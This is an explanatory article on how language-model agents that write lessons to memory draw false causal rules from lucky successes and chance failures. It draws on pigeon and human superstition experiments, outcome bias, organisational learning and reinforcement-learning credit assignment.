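# Superstitious lessons: how language-model agents draw false rules from lucky successes and misread failures

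## What a superstitious lesson is

A superstitious lesson is false advice that an AI agent writes for its own later use after misreading what happened in an earlier run. An agent here is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that carries out a task by using tools (running a search, calling a program, editing a file) and reading the results. In many agents, the model writes down what it appears to have learned when a task ends, and a later run begins with that note in the prompt. The note is superstitious when it claims a nonexistent link between an action and an outcome. Psychologists use the word similarly, for a habit that an animal or a person keeps because a reward once happened to follow it.

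Suppose an agent reloads a web page for no good reason and then submits the form on it successfully. If it notes that reloading is part of the procedure, it will waste a few seconds in every later run. Another agent hits a temporary network fault while exporting a file and notes that the export tool is unreliable. That note is also false, and it can lead the agent to use a worse tool for months.

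### Learning without training

A language model's behaviour depends on the text in its prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Agents mostly run on models whose weights no longer change. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as one that finishes a task, resets, and discards whatever it learned. A written lesson can still be used in later tasks, because adding it to the prompt can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

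The process runs in a loop:

1. The agent runs an episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to outcome. The record of its actions and observations is the trajectory.
2. An evaluator decides whether the episode succeeded. The evaluator can be a program (a set of software tests, say), a person or another model.
3. A model call, the lesson writer, receives the task, the trajectory and the outcome, and produces a lesson in plain text.
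4. The harness, meaning the prompts, parsers, checks and tools around the model, stores the lesson in a file or database.
5. When a later task begins, the harness puts the lesson into the prompt of another model call, the lesson reader, which then acts.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the simplest version of steps 3 and 4. The agent turns the task instruction $x$, the trajectory $\tau$ and the outcome $r$ into a free-form lesson $u$, then appends $u$ to its memory without testing it. More elaborate systems merge duplicates, rank entries and delete some of them. The best-known designs are Reflexion, in which the agent writes a post-mortem after a failed attempt, and ExpeL, which draws rules of thumb by comparing successes with failures.

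Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that an agent's decisions determine what enters its memory, which in turn shapes its next decisions. A bad entry can therefore do damage long after the episode that produced it.

The trouble starts at step 3. The outcome is often a single word, success or failure, for a trajectory that may contain dozens of actions. The lesson writer has to work out which of those actions mattered, a problem called credit assignment, and often has only one episode to work from. Some outcomes have nothing to do with any choice the agent made.

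### Sound decisions that fail, poor decisions that succeed

The standard way to think about this comes from research on human decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, hold that the quality of a decision doesn't depend on information that arrives only afterward. A decision is sound if it was the best choice given what the decision-maker knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out.

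Suppose an agent has to export a company's sales data every night and can use either of two tools at the same cost. The agent can read a log in which tool A succeeded in 170 of its last 200 runs (85%) and tool B in 120 of its last 200 (60%). Chance alone could shift either figure by a few points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, so tool A is the sound choice and tool B the poor one. If each tool now runs 100 more times at its recorded rate, the expected results fall into four groups. The names in brackets come from a chart by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, which Mauboussin reproduces for investors in *More Than You Know*.

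| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision (tool A) | 85 runs (deserved success) | 15 runs (bad break) |
| Poor decision (tool B) | 60 runs (dumb luck) | 40 runs (poetic justice) |

A bad break in this sense is a chance failure, in which a sound decision happens to turn out badly. Dumb luck is a lucky success, in which a poor decision happens to turn out well. Mark Otto, a statistician who writes about the same four groups in Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), observes that people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, while a decision analyst judges them by their quality. He thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the decision is rewarded before anyone notices that it was poor.

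If a lesson writer replaces the people and judges by outcome alone, it praises the choice of tool after every success and faults it after every failure. It therefore misjudges the 60 lucky successes and the 15 chance failures, or 75 of the 200 episodes, even though the log was available and the evaluator never made a mistake. Most real tasks are harder, because nobody has run each alternative 200 times and the rows of the table are not labeled.

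### Three ways to draw a false lesson

A misattributed failure is one that is blamed on the wrong cause. For example, a website rejects an agent's form because the agent's login has expired. The lesson writer sees a date field in the trajectory and concludes that the site does not accept European dates. In later runs, the agent will rearrange dates and still fail whenever the login expires. A chance failure is also misattributed if the lesson writer blames it on the agent's decision.

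An agent can draw a false rule from a lucky success. For example, it uses tool B once, the export works, and it records the lesson that tool B should be used for exports. In a less obvious case, the agent skips checking the exported file, the file happens to be intact, and the agent concludes that the check is unnecessary. An unchecked file is usually fine, so the next several episodes will seem to confirm the lesson.

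A lesson can name the right cause and still claim too much by making a general rule from one case. Suppose tool A fails on one file of sales data because the file contains a corrupted row. An agent can correctly record that the row caused this failure, but the broader lesson "Tool A cannot handle sales data" is false. Du calls this over-generalization, which means applying a lesson from one context blindly in another. Successes can lead to it too, and Ding and colleagues warn of a skill that an agent distils from one successful trajectory and then replays in a situation it no longer fits.

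The three errors often occur together. An agent that writes "Avoid tool A" after a chance failure blames its choice of tool for a failure the choice did not cause, and makes a standing rule from a single incident.

### Hallucinations and outdated lessons

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces within an answer, such as a citation to a book that does not exist. A superstitious lesson, by contrast, usually draws on real events. Tool A did fail that night, and the rest of the trajectory may be recorded accurately. Only the causal claim is false, so checking the lesson's facts against the record would not expose the error.

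Spurious patterns are associations that do not reflect a causal relationship. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) distinguishes those in an agent's memory from those inside a single response. A misleading cue within one response disappears when the response ends, but one in memory remains available on every later turn. When the agent acts on the false association, that action becomes part of the next trajectory, from which the agent draws its next lesson.

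A superstitious lesson is false from the moment the agent writes it, whereas an outdated lesson was once true. Du's example of an outdated lesson is a stored set of instructions for an interface that has since changed. Dates and version numbers help with outdated lessons because the harness can retire old entries or prefer newer ones. They don't help with superstitious lessons, and a preference for recent entries can even favour a new superstition over an older, sound lesson. Exposing a superstitious lesson requires other evidence, such as an episode run without the lesson, or with a different action, to show what would have happened otherwise.

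### One more failure of tool A

In the nightly export example, the agent reads the log and picks tool A, and the export fails with a connection error. Tool A has now succeeded in 170 of 201 runs, or 84.6%, while tool B's success rate is still 60%. The failure lowered tool A's rate by less than half a percentage point. Tool A would have to fail 84 times in a row, counting this one, before its rate dropped below tool B's.

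Still, "Avoid tool A" is a natural lesson to write. The lesson writer sees only one trajectory, which ends in failure, and the most conspicuous choice in it is the choice of tool. The instruction to write a lesson also implies that there is one. An accurate note would be duller, since it would only record that tool A fails about 15 times in 100, that this was one of those times, and that the agent should keep using it.

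A careful lesson writer that resists the temptation once will face it again. In the next 100 runs, tool A will fail about 15 times, and each failure is another chance to draw the same lesson. About twice in those runs, it will fail on two consecutive nights, which looks like a pattern but isn't one if the failures are independent.

Suppose the agent writes a lesson against tool A the first time it fails, and every later run follows that lesson. Tool A fails 15% of the time, so its first failure comes after six or seven runs on average, and the agent will probably abandon its better tool within a fortnight. From then on it can expect 40 failed exports in every 100 instead of 15. Tool A's record stops changing because the agent no longer uses it. Du describes the same trap with an agent that wrongly concludes that a particular call always returns errors, so it avoids the call and never collects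 the evidence that would overturn the belief.

Tool B will soon fail too, usually within two or three runs, and the agent may draw another lesson from that failure. Its memory may then contain advice against both tools.

### When one failure is good evidence

All of this assumes that tool A's failures are independent, so a failure tonight leaves the chance of a failure tomorrow at 15%. But tool failures often persist from one episode to the next. A server stays down until someone repairs it, or every call fails until someone renews an expired password. In such cases, a single failure is evidence about what will happen next.

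Switching to tool B after a failure would be sound reasoning if tool A's failures came from breakdowns that lasted ten nights on average. In this version of the example, tool A still succeeds 85% of the time over the long run, but it always works when it is in order and always fails when it is broken. After a failure, it has a 90% chance of failing again the next night, so tool B, with its 60% success rate, is a much better choice for tomorrow.

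Using tool B instead is sound only for a while, because the breakdown may end on any night. If the agent waits without testing tool A, tool A becomes the better choice on the tenth night after the failure, when its chance of success passes 60% again. A quick test call could show sooner whether it works. Even here, the correct lesson is "use tool B for now", not "avoid tool A" with no end date.

A total of 170 successes in 200 runs fits both independent failures and ten-night breakdowns, but the order of the failures can distinguish them. About 27 of the 30 failures would be directly followed by another if they came from ten-night breakdowns, compared with four or five if they were independent. The error itself may also help, because a notice of scheduled maintenance means something different from a dropped connection. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) similarly treats picking the less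 reliable tool after a failure as a clear error when the record states that failures are independent, and as a more debatable choice when it doesn't specify.

How much one outcome teaches also depends on how much is already known. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who knows nothing about the share of red cards in a deck learns something from each draw, while someone who knows that the deck is an ordinary one, and puts each card back, learns nothing. Tool A has 200 recorded runs, so one more result should barely change an agent's estimate of its reliability. For a new tool with two successes in two runs, one failure lowers the success rate from 100% to 67%, which justifies some doubt, though hardly a permanent ban.

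Software engineers have a way to act on failures without drawing permanent conclusions from them. *Circuit Breaker pattern*, Microsoft's cloud design guidance page, describes a component that sits between a program and a remote service and counts recent failures. When the count passes a threshold within a set period, the component blocks further calls and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, it lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it restores normal service, and if any fails, it blocks calls again and restarts the timer. The lesson "Avoid tool A" has no threshold, timer or trial call. A lesson with all three would read something like "if tool A fails three nights running, use tool B and test tool A again after a week".

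## Accidental reinforcement in pigeons, people and organisations, 1948 to 2009

An agent that gives up a good tool after one night of failures has mistaken a sequence of events for cause and effect. Psychologists were studying that mistake in animals and people long before language-model agents existed. The best-known study is a five-page paper on hungry pigeons. The paper's observations have held up better than its explanation of them.

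### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight pigeons developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting each occurrence. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these habits had been noticeable before the regular feedings began.

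Skinner explained the pigeons' behaviour by reinforcement, the process by which a reward makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. If a bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, it then turns more often. This makes it more likely to be turning at the next feeding, which strengthens the habit again. On this account, food can reinforce an action by arriving soon after it, even if the action didn't produce the food.

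One of Skinner's pigeons hopped from its right foot to its left while food came once a minute. After he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost stopped, a decline psychologists call extinction. The hop came back when the feedings resumed, but after a second extinction the bird began walking around the cage instead. Skinner compared such habits to the rituals of card players and to a bowler twisting an arm after releasing the ball.

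### What the birds did between feedings

Skinner's paper contains little measurement beyond a record of that one bird's hops. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) observed pigeons more closely. They fed four birds 64 times a session regardless of behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, showing what each bird did in each second after a feeding.

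The behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities, and food rarely arrived during them. Later in the interval each bird began a terminal response, which usually continued until the food came. In all four birds the terminal response eventually became pecking at the wall around the hopper.

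The way pecking appeared is hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else, and food arrived during that behaviour more often than during any other. By his account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, after roughly 450 feedings. It had not pecked in any earlier session, so accidental rewards could not have been strengthening its pecking before the switch.

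Pigeons normally peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag thought most of the birds were pecking in anticipation of it, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. They didn't claim this explained every case. One of their own birds had kept its head in the hopper opening as its terminal response for weeks, and other laboratories had seen habits other than pecking last for long periods.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985) then recorded pigeons in nine experiments, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) describe in their review, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. The birds turned away from the hopper after eating and came back partway through the interval, then stepped, bobbed their heads and pressed their breasts against the wall. Pecking was less prominent than in 1971, but the birds again behaved like one another. They did much the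 same even when the experimenters withheld food from any bird that was near the hopper in the last three seconds of the interval. Timberlake and Lucas interpreted the sequence as a compressed version of how pigeons search a field for grain. Chickens on similar schedules scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild relatives do when they forage.

Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times in lectures and that the ritual took an unpredictable form each time.

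### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

In 1978 Peter Killeen tested whether a pigeon that behaves as though its hop brings food is unable to tell the events it causes from the events it doesn't. A lit key in the middle of a panel sometimes went dark because the bird pecked it and sometimes went dark by itself. The bird then chose between two side keys. One brought a reward if the bird had turned off the light, and the other if it hadn't. The pigeons chose correctly in 80% to 90% of trials. They favoured whichever key brought more reward, and they were more likely to indicate that they had turned off the light when it went dark soon after a peck. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from such biases rather than from an inability to detect causes.

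Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), repeated the test with six pigeons, using food and a three-second blackout as well as a light going off. The birds were fairly accurate at judging whether they had caused the light to go off, less accurate about the blackout, and close to chance about food. Extra training barely helped. Eating may disrupt a bird's memory of what came before it, or turn its body away from the keys. The birds had no general tendency to report that they had caused the event, and most of their bias was a preference for the right-hand key.

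Skinner was right that hungry pigeons fed on a timer settle into routines that have no effect on the food, but accidental reinforcement probably shapes much less of the routine than he thought. If food arriving soon after a peck were enough to reinforce pecking, a pigeon that had learned to peck a key for food should keep pecking once the food came regardless, because many feedings would still follow a peck. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pecking usually declined in such experiments, often almost to nothing. Some evidence supports Skinner, including experiments cited by Gomes-Ng and colleagues in which three earned rewards were enough to keep an animal responding after its responses no longer produced the reward. But several of the experiments that reported lasting superstitions used coloured lights, and a light that comes on before food can make a pigeon peck without any accidental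 reward.

Some therapists give patients attention or treats on a timer to reduce problem behaviour such as self-injury. Skinner's account suggests that these rewards would sometimes follow the behaviour by chance and entrench it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a meta-analysis that instead found a large reduction in problem behaviour, and they knew of no applied study in which a patient had developed a superstitious habit. Accidental reinforcement may happen, but it appears to be rare and short-lived.

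### People with levers and buttons

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, put 20 students in a room with three large levers and a counter. Points appeared on the counter, along with a red lamp and a buzzer, on fixed or variable schedules of 30 or 60 seconds. Nothing the students did affected the points, and nobody had asked them to do anything in particular. Three of the 20 developed persistent superstitions.

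The error is more common when a useless action comes just before a useful one. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward every 30 seconds on average, and pressing the other never did. Most people kept pressing both, because they often pressed the useless button shortly before a rewarded press on the working one. They stopped when the experimenters imposed a delay between pressing the useless button and any later reward. An agent that reloads a page before submitting a form faces the same problem, except that nothing in its record separates the two steps.

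Frequent success also makes people overestimate their influence. Researchers measure real influence with a quantity called ΔP, the chance of the outcome after the action minus its chance without the action:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

*Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (2019) describes a classic experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson in which people judged how much control a button gave them over a green light. When pressing the button did not change the chance of the light coming on (ΔP = 0), people still thought they had more control if the light came on often than if it came on rarely.

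The reason may be that a more frequent outcome coincides with more presses. Suppose someone presses the button on 20 of 40 trials. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not they press, 15 presses will coincide with it. If it comes on 25% of the time, only five will. ΔP is zero in both cases, but the person has three times as many coincidences to remember in the first. They could find out that pressing has no effect by comparing these trials with the 20 on which they didn't press, but someone who presses every time has no such trials to compare.

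*Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020) reports the same effect with a light bulb. The frequency of success accounted for about 14% of the variance in how much control people felt in the first experiment and about half in the second, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. People who felt more control also persisted longer once rewards became scarce. However, *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* (2015) notes that people's judgements of control track quite subtle changes in ΔP, and come close to zero when there is no control and the outcome is infrequent.

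Rules for preventing bad events are especially hard to test. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which people tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, though nothing they did affected it. Those who saw the word only every six minutes, or never, were more confident than the other groups that they had found a way to control it. An agent that takes a useless precaution against a rare fault would likewise see a long run without the fault.

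Ingvarsson and Fernandez distrust many of the human studies because people who can speak may make up a rule to explain a coincidence and then follow it. That is a fair objection if the question is whether reward alone builds habits. But agents that write lessons also make up rules and then follow them, so the human studies are more relevant to these agents than the pigeon studies are.

### Judging a decision after the result

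Most lesson writers know how an episode ended before they assess what happened in it. Baron and Hershey ran five studies of how such knowledge affects people's judgements. In one case, a physician recommends a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the physician's thinking higher when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the physician knew the same facts and made the same choice in both versions. Psychologists call this outcome bias. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but their ratings still changed with the outcome.

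Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a result as more predictable once it is known. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some of them that one of the endings had happened, then asked everyone how likely each ending was, given the facts in the account. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had not, and they were largely unaware that the information had affected them.

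The two biases support each other. In the nightly export example, outcome bias makes tool A look like a poor choice after a failure. Hindsight bias makes the failure look foreseeable, so a slow response early in the trajectory looks like a warning the agent should have noticed, although the response may have been just as slow on nights when the export worked.

### Superstitious learning in organisations

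Organisations also learn from experience, but they have far fewer trials than a pigeon does. A company may launch one major product a year, with hundreds of decisions behind it. Levinthal and March noted in *The myopia of learning* (1993) that many people regarded the ability to learn as an important source of competitive advantage. But Barbara Levitt and James March had already used the term "superstitious learning" in *Organizational Learning* (1988) for cases in which people have a compelling sense of having learned something but have misjudged the links between their actions and the outcomes.

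Levitt and March thought this most likely when results barely depend on what the organisation does. In very good times, almost any routine appears to work. If 90% of launches succeed in a booming market and a firm reorganises its sales team before each one, the reorganisation will appear to work nine times in ten. In very bad times nothing works, and the firm may abandon sound routines. Easy and difficult targets have a similar effect, because they change how often people call a result a success. This is the same problem as with the green light, except that a firm can rarely run a year without the reorganisation to see what would have happened.

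### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used what they called the "hot stove effect" to explain why people and organisations often appear to avoid risk and resist change. They showed that ordinary learning can produce this behaviour without the usual explanation of a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty, because a learner stops collecting evidence about whatever it avoids.

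In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell states that a learner that pursues what looks good and avoids what looks bad will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a familiar supplier that delivers 70% of orders on time, and each tries a new supplier for four orders. A firm stays with the new supplier if at least three of the four arrive on time, and otherwise goes back to the familiar one for good. Firms that stay review the full record after 100 orders and leave if fewer than 70 were on time.

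If the new supplier is better, delivering 80% of orders on time, about 181 of the firms will still see two or more late deliveries in the first four orders and wrongly reject it. If it is worse, delivering 60% on time, about 475 firms will by luck see at most one late delivery in the first four and wrongly stay with it.

| | New supplier better (80%), firm thinks it worse | New supplier worse (60%), firm thinks it better |
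|---|---|---|
| After 4 orders | 181 firms | 475 firms |
| After 100 orders | about 185 firms | about 17 firms |

At first, more than twice as many firms wrongly trusted a bad supplier as wrongly rejected a good one, but the false trust almost disappears because those firms keep receiving late deliveries. The 181 firms that initially rejected a good supplier receive no more deliveries from it, so they can't discover their mistake, and about four more firms join them after an unlucky first 100 orders. They keep losing about ten punctual deliveries in every 100. Another trial of four orders, judged by itself, would correct all but about 33 of them.

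The problem remains when a firm cuts back instead of stopping, and Denrell's paper extends the theory to that case. A firm that sends the doubtful supplier one order in ten must place 1,000 orders to learn as much about that supplier as a loyal customer learns from 100.

A false belief that an action is good corrects itself only if the action does worse than the learner expects. Firms dropped the bad supplier because they knew that 70% was available elsewhere. A useless but harmless action never does worse than expected. The food came every 15 seconds whether or not the pigeon turned, and the form goes through whether or not the agent reloads the page. Such lessons can last as long as lessons to avoid an action, unless somebody tries the task without the useless step.

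### When a false association is worth having

Some errors are cheap enough to tolerate. Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, which appeared in print in 2009, modelled when natural selection would favour treating one event as the cause of another. Let $p$ be the probability that the second event really does follow from the first, $b$ the benefit of having responded if it does, and $c$ the cost of responding. Responding pays on average when

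$$pb > c$$

Suppose an antelope hears the grass rustle. Running away uses one unit of energy, and escaping a lion is worth 500. If a lion causes one rustle in 100, an antelope that always runs will be wrong 99 times in 100. Over 100 rustles, it uses 100 units and gains 500. Running would still bring a net gain if a lion caused only one rustle in 400. Foster and Kokko also found that selection can favour responses to signals that are never connected to the danger, if the animal cannot distinguish them from signals that are.

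The model shows when a tendency to see causes would be beneficial, but not whether animals have one. Gomes-Ng and colleagues consider their results somewhat inconsistent with such an inborn tendency, since their pigeons favoured "I did it" only when something else, such as the position of the key, biased them towards it.

The inequality is still useful for deciding which doubtful lessons an agent should follow. "Check the exported file" might take a second per run and occasionally prevent a serious mistake, so it could be worth following even if the evidence for it is weak. Following "Avoid tool A" loses 25 successful exports in every 100 and prevents no rare disaster.

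### From pigeons to written lessons

An agent shares several of these difficulties. It sees an outcome shortly after a series of actions and doesn't know what would have happened if it had acted differently. If it usually succeeds, most of its habits, including useless ones, will be followed by success. Any rule it writes against using a tool exposes it to the hot stove effect, because avoiding the tool keeps it from gathering evidence that could correct the rule.

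A language model can form a rule much faster than a pigeon forms a habit. Skinner allowed that a single feeding could strengthen a response, but his birds ate four times a minute, and Staddon and Simmelhag's birds took as many as 38 sessions to settle on pecking. A language model can write "never use tool A for exports" after one episode. That rule also covers every future export, including kinds the agent has never attempted, whereas the pigeon's habit is limited to its cage.

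A pigeon's habit also weakens when the food stops. Even the bird that hopped 10,000 times had almost stopped hopping by the end. A stored sentence stays the same even after 50 disappointing runs, unless the harness counts those runs or a model rewrites the sentence. One lesson reader may ignore it, but it will still be in the next reader's prompt.

Unlike pigeons, language-model agents can reason about chance. Given tool A's log, a model can recognise one more failure as ordinary bad luck. An experiment in October 2026 examined whether models do this unprompted, using outcomes decided by chance. Baron and Hershey's studies give reason for caution, because the students in them let outcomes affect their judgments even though they knew outcomes shouldn't count.

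## Credit assignment in reinforcement learning: how numerical learners average out luck

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. On a single trial, it credits useless actions as readily as Skinner thought his pigeons did. It mostly recovers because each trial changes it only slightly, and over many trials the changes largely cancel out for actions that make no difference. When a language-model agent writes down a lesson, the lesson usually isn't corrected in this way.

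### One reward for many decisions

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) describes the serious difficulty of dividing credit for a complex strategy's success among the many decisions behind it. When a chess program wins in 40 moves, the result alone doesn't identify which moves won the game. Minsky suggested rewarding the machine for reaching partial goals and starting it on easier problems.

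Credit assignment is harder when feedback is delayed. *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1984) explored a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program got feedback only when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track, which could be many movements after the mistake. One part of the program chose the movements, and another part, the critic, learned to estimate how well the balancing was going at each moment.

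Researchers describe the problem with a few standard quantities. The return of an action at step $t$ is the total reward that follows it:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward just after the action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a success worth 1 arrives right after the fifth action, the return is 1 for the fifth action, 0.81 for the third and about 0.66 for the first. Discounting therefore gives more credit to later actions, which is misleading when an early action decided the outcome.

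An eligibility trace is a mark that an action leaves behind and that fades with time:

$$e_t(a) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(a) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the learner takes action } a \text{ at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, helps set how fast the mark fades. When a reward arrives, each action receives credit in proportion to what is left of its mark. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.8, an action from four steps ago gets 41% as much credit as the latest one.

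A baseline $b$ is the return the learner would expect anyway, and the advantage is the surplus over it:

$$A_t = G_t - b$$

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time can use 0.6 as its baseline, so a success counts as +0.4 and a failure as −0.6. Without a baseline, every success counts in favour of whatever the agent did, even on tasks it almost always completes.

### Five coin tosses

A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic rule for improving a policy:

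$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the policy $\pi$. The last factor is the direction in which to change these numbers so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely in situation $s_t$. The return and a small step size $\alpha$ determine how far to change them. The formula does not measure whether the action contributed to the return.

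Suppose an episode has five steps, and at each step the agent tosses a coin to choose between actions A and B. Only the choice at step 3 affects the outcome. The episode succeeds 80% of the time if the agent chooses A there and 40% of the time if it chooses B. A success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and there is no discounting.

The coin gives A, B, B, A, B, and the episode succeeds. From this one result, all five actions look equally good, and REINFORCE makes them all more likely. But four of them had no effect, and the other, B at step 3, was the poor choice, so the success was lucky, as are a third of all successes in the example. The update is small, though. If $\theta$ holds the log-odds of each choice and the step size is 0.1, the probability of each chosen action rises only from 50% to about 51%.

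Over many episodes, the changes at the four useless steps roughly cancel out. The agent succeeds 60% of the time after either choice at step 1, so successes raise the probabilities of A and B equally often. At step 3, successes raise the probability of A twice as often as that of B.

A standard error shows how many episodes it takes to see this. It is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into a measurement, in this case the success rate after A minus the success rate after B. If the agent chooses each action at step 3 in half of $n$ episodes, the standard error of the difference is

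$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n/2} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8}{n}}$$

The real difference is 0.4. After five episodes the standard error is also 0.4, so the difference is hard to tell from noise. After 20 episodes the standard error is 0.2, and the difference is two standard errors from zero. At a useless step, where the success rate is 60% either way, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.96/n}$ and takes 24 episodes to fall to 0.2. So it takes about 20 to 25 episodes to separate the one step that matters from the four useless ones. Halving the standard error again would take four times as many episodes.

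Two standard errors is a modest threshold. With 20 episodes, the measured effect of step 3 will fall short of it about half the time, and the real difference doesn't reach three standard errors from zero until 45 episodes. Each useless step also has about a 5% chance of passing the two-error threshold by luck, so with four useless steps, at least one will look important in nearly one experiment out of five.

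REINFORCE is slower than this without a baseline, because failures earn 0 and change nothing. Before the step size is applied, the average change at step 3 is 0.1 per episode in favour of A, while the random changes at a useless step have a standard deviation of 0.39. The real effect needs 60 episodes to reach two standard errors of that noise:

$$n = 4 \times \frac{0.15}{0.1^2} = 60$$

Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 keeps the average change the same but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.24. The variance in the formula falls from 0.15 to 0.06, so 24 episodes are enough.

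Repetition removes only the errors that come from chance. If the agent chooses A at step 2 whenever it chooses A at step 3, it will still credit both actions after a thousand episodes. For a similar reason, people in Catania and Cutts's experiment kept pressing the useless button before the working one. A useless action can also become a habit by accident, since no result moves its probability back to 50%.

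### Looking for causes more directly

A learner can assign credit before an episode ends if it can predict how the episode will go. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced methods that learn from the change between successive predictions. In the example, a critic that knows the odds predicts a 60% chance of success before step 3, then 80% after A or 40% after B. This change is credited to step 3, which caused it, even if the episode later fails by chance. The remaining luck affects the credit given to step 5, where it averages out over many episodes.

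Hindsight credit assignment, one of the methods cited in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), works backwards from the result. In a simple version, the credit that a success gives to action $a$ is

$$1 - \frac{\pi(a)}{h(a \mid \text{success})}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is how often the agent chooses $a$, and $h$ is how often it had chosen $a$ in episodes that succeeded. Two thirds of successful episodes have A at step 3, compared with half of all episodes, so A gets a credit of 0.25. B gets −0.5, which means it is penalised even when the episode succeeds. At the useless steps, $h$ and $\pi$ are both one half and the credit is zero. The method therefore handles lucky successes correctly, but it has to estimate $h$ from many episodes, just as the critic has to learn the odds.

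A counterfactual test returns to the same point and changes one action. Some simulators can also replay the same chance events, but a live website usually can't do either. If any luck that saves an episode after B would also have saved it after A, then with the luck replayed, swapping a useless action never changes the result. Swapping the action at step 3 changes it in 40% of pairs, so finding a change would take two or three pairs on average. If the simulator can return to step 3 but can't replay the luck, the test still needs about 20 runs.

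Much of the training of language-model agents uses a cheaper comparison. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{G_i - \text{mean}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}{\text{std}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}$$

The group's average is the baseline, so an easy task no longer makes every action look good. But every step in an attempt receives the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at a simulated science experiment that earn the same low score. One agent fails to collect the materials, while the other collects them correctly but misreads the results. GRPO penalises the second agent for collecting the materials correctly as well as for misreading the results.

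Terzolo and colleagues' remedy has the model grade itself on each part of the task and name the turn that decided it. The grades can redistribute the reward among the parts but can't increase the total. Scores were 11.5 points higher than with GRPO on the science tasks and 9.8 points higher on a grid game, with no clear gain on two research tasks. They didn't measure whether the model had named the right turns.

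GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in preliminary runs on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 59% to 64% of groups. A variant called GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. This lets it learn from some groups in which every attempt succeeds, but not from those in which every attempt fails.

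### What one written lesson lacks, and what it has

Minsky described a simple learner that stores the probability $p$ of an action and, after a reward, changes it to

$$p_{\text{new}} = q\,p + (1 - q)$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1. A $q$ near 1 makes learning slow but reliable. With $q$ at 0.9, the stored value is about as steady as a plain average of 19 results. With $q$ at 0, a single reward sends the probability straight to 1. "Always use tool B for exports", written after one success, is close to learning with $q$ at 0.

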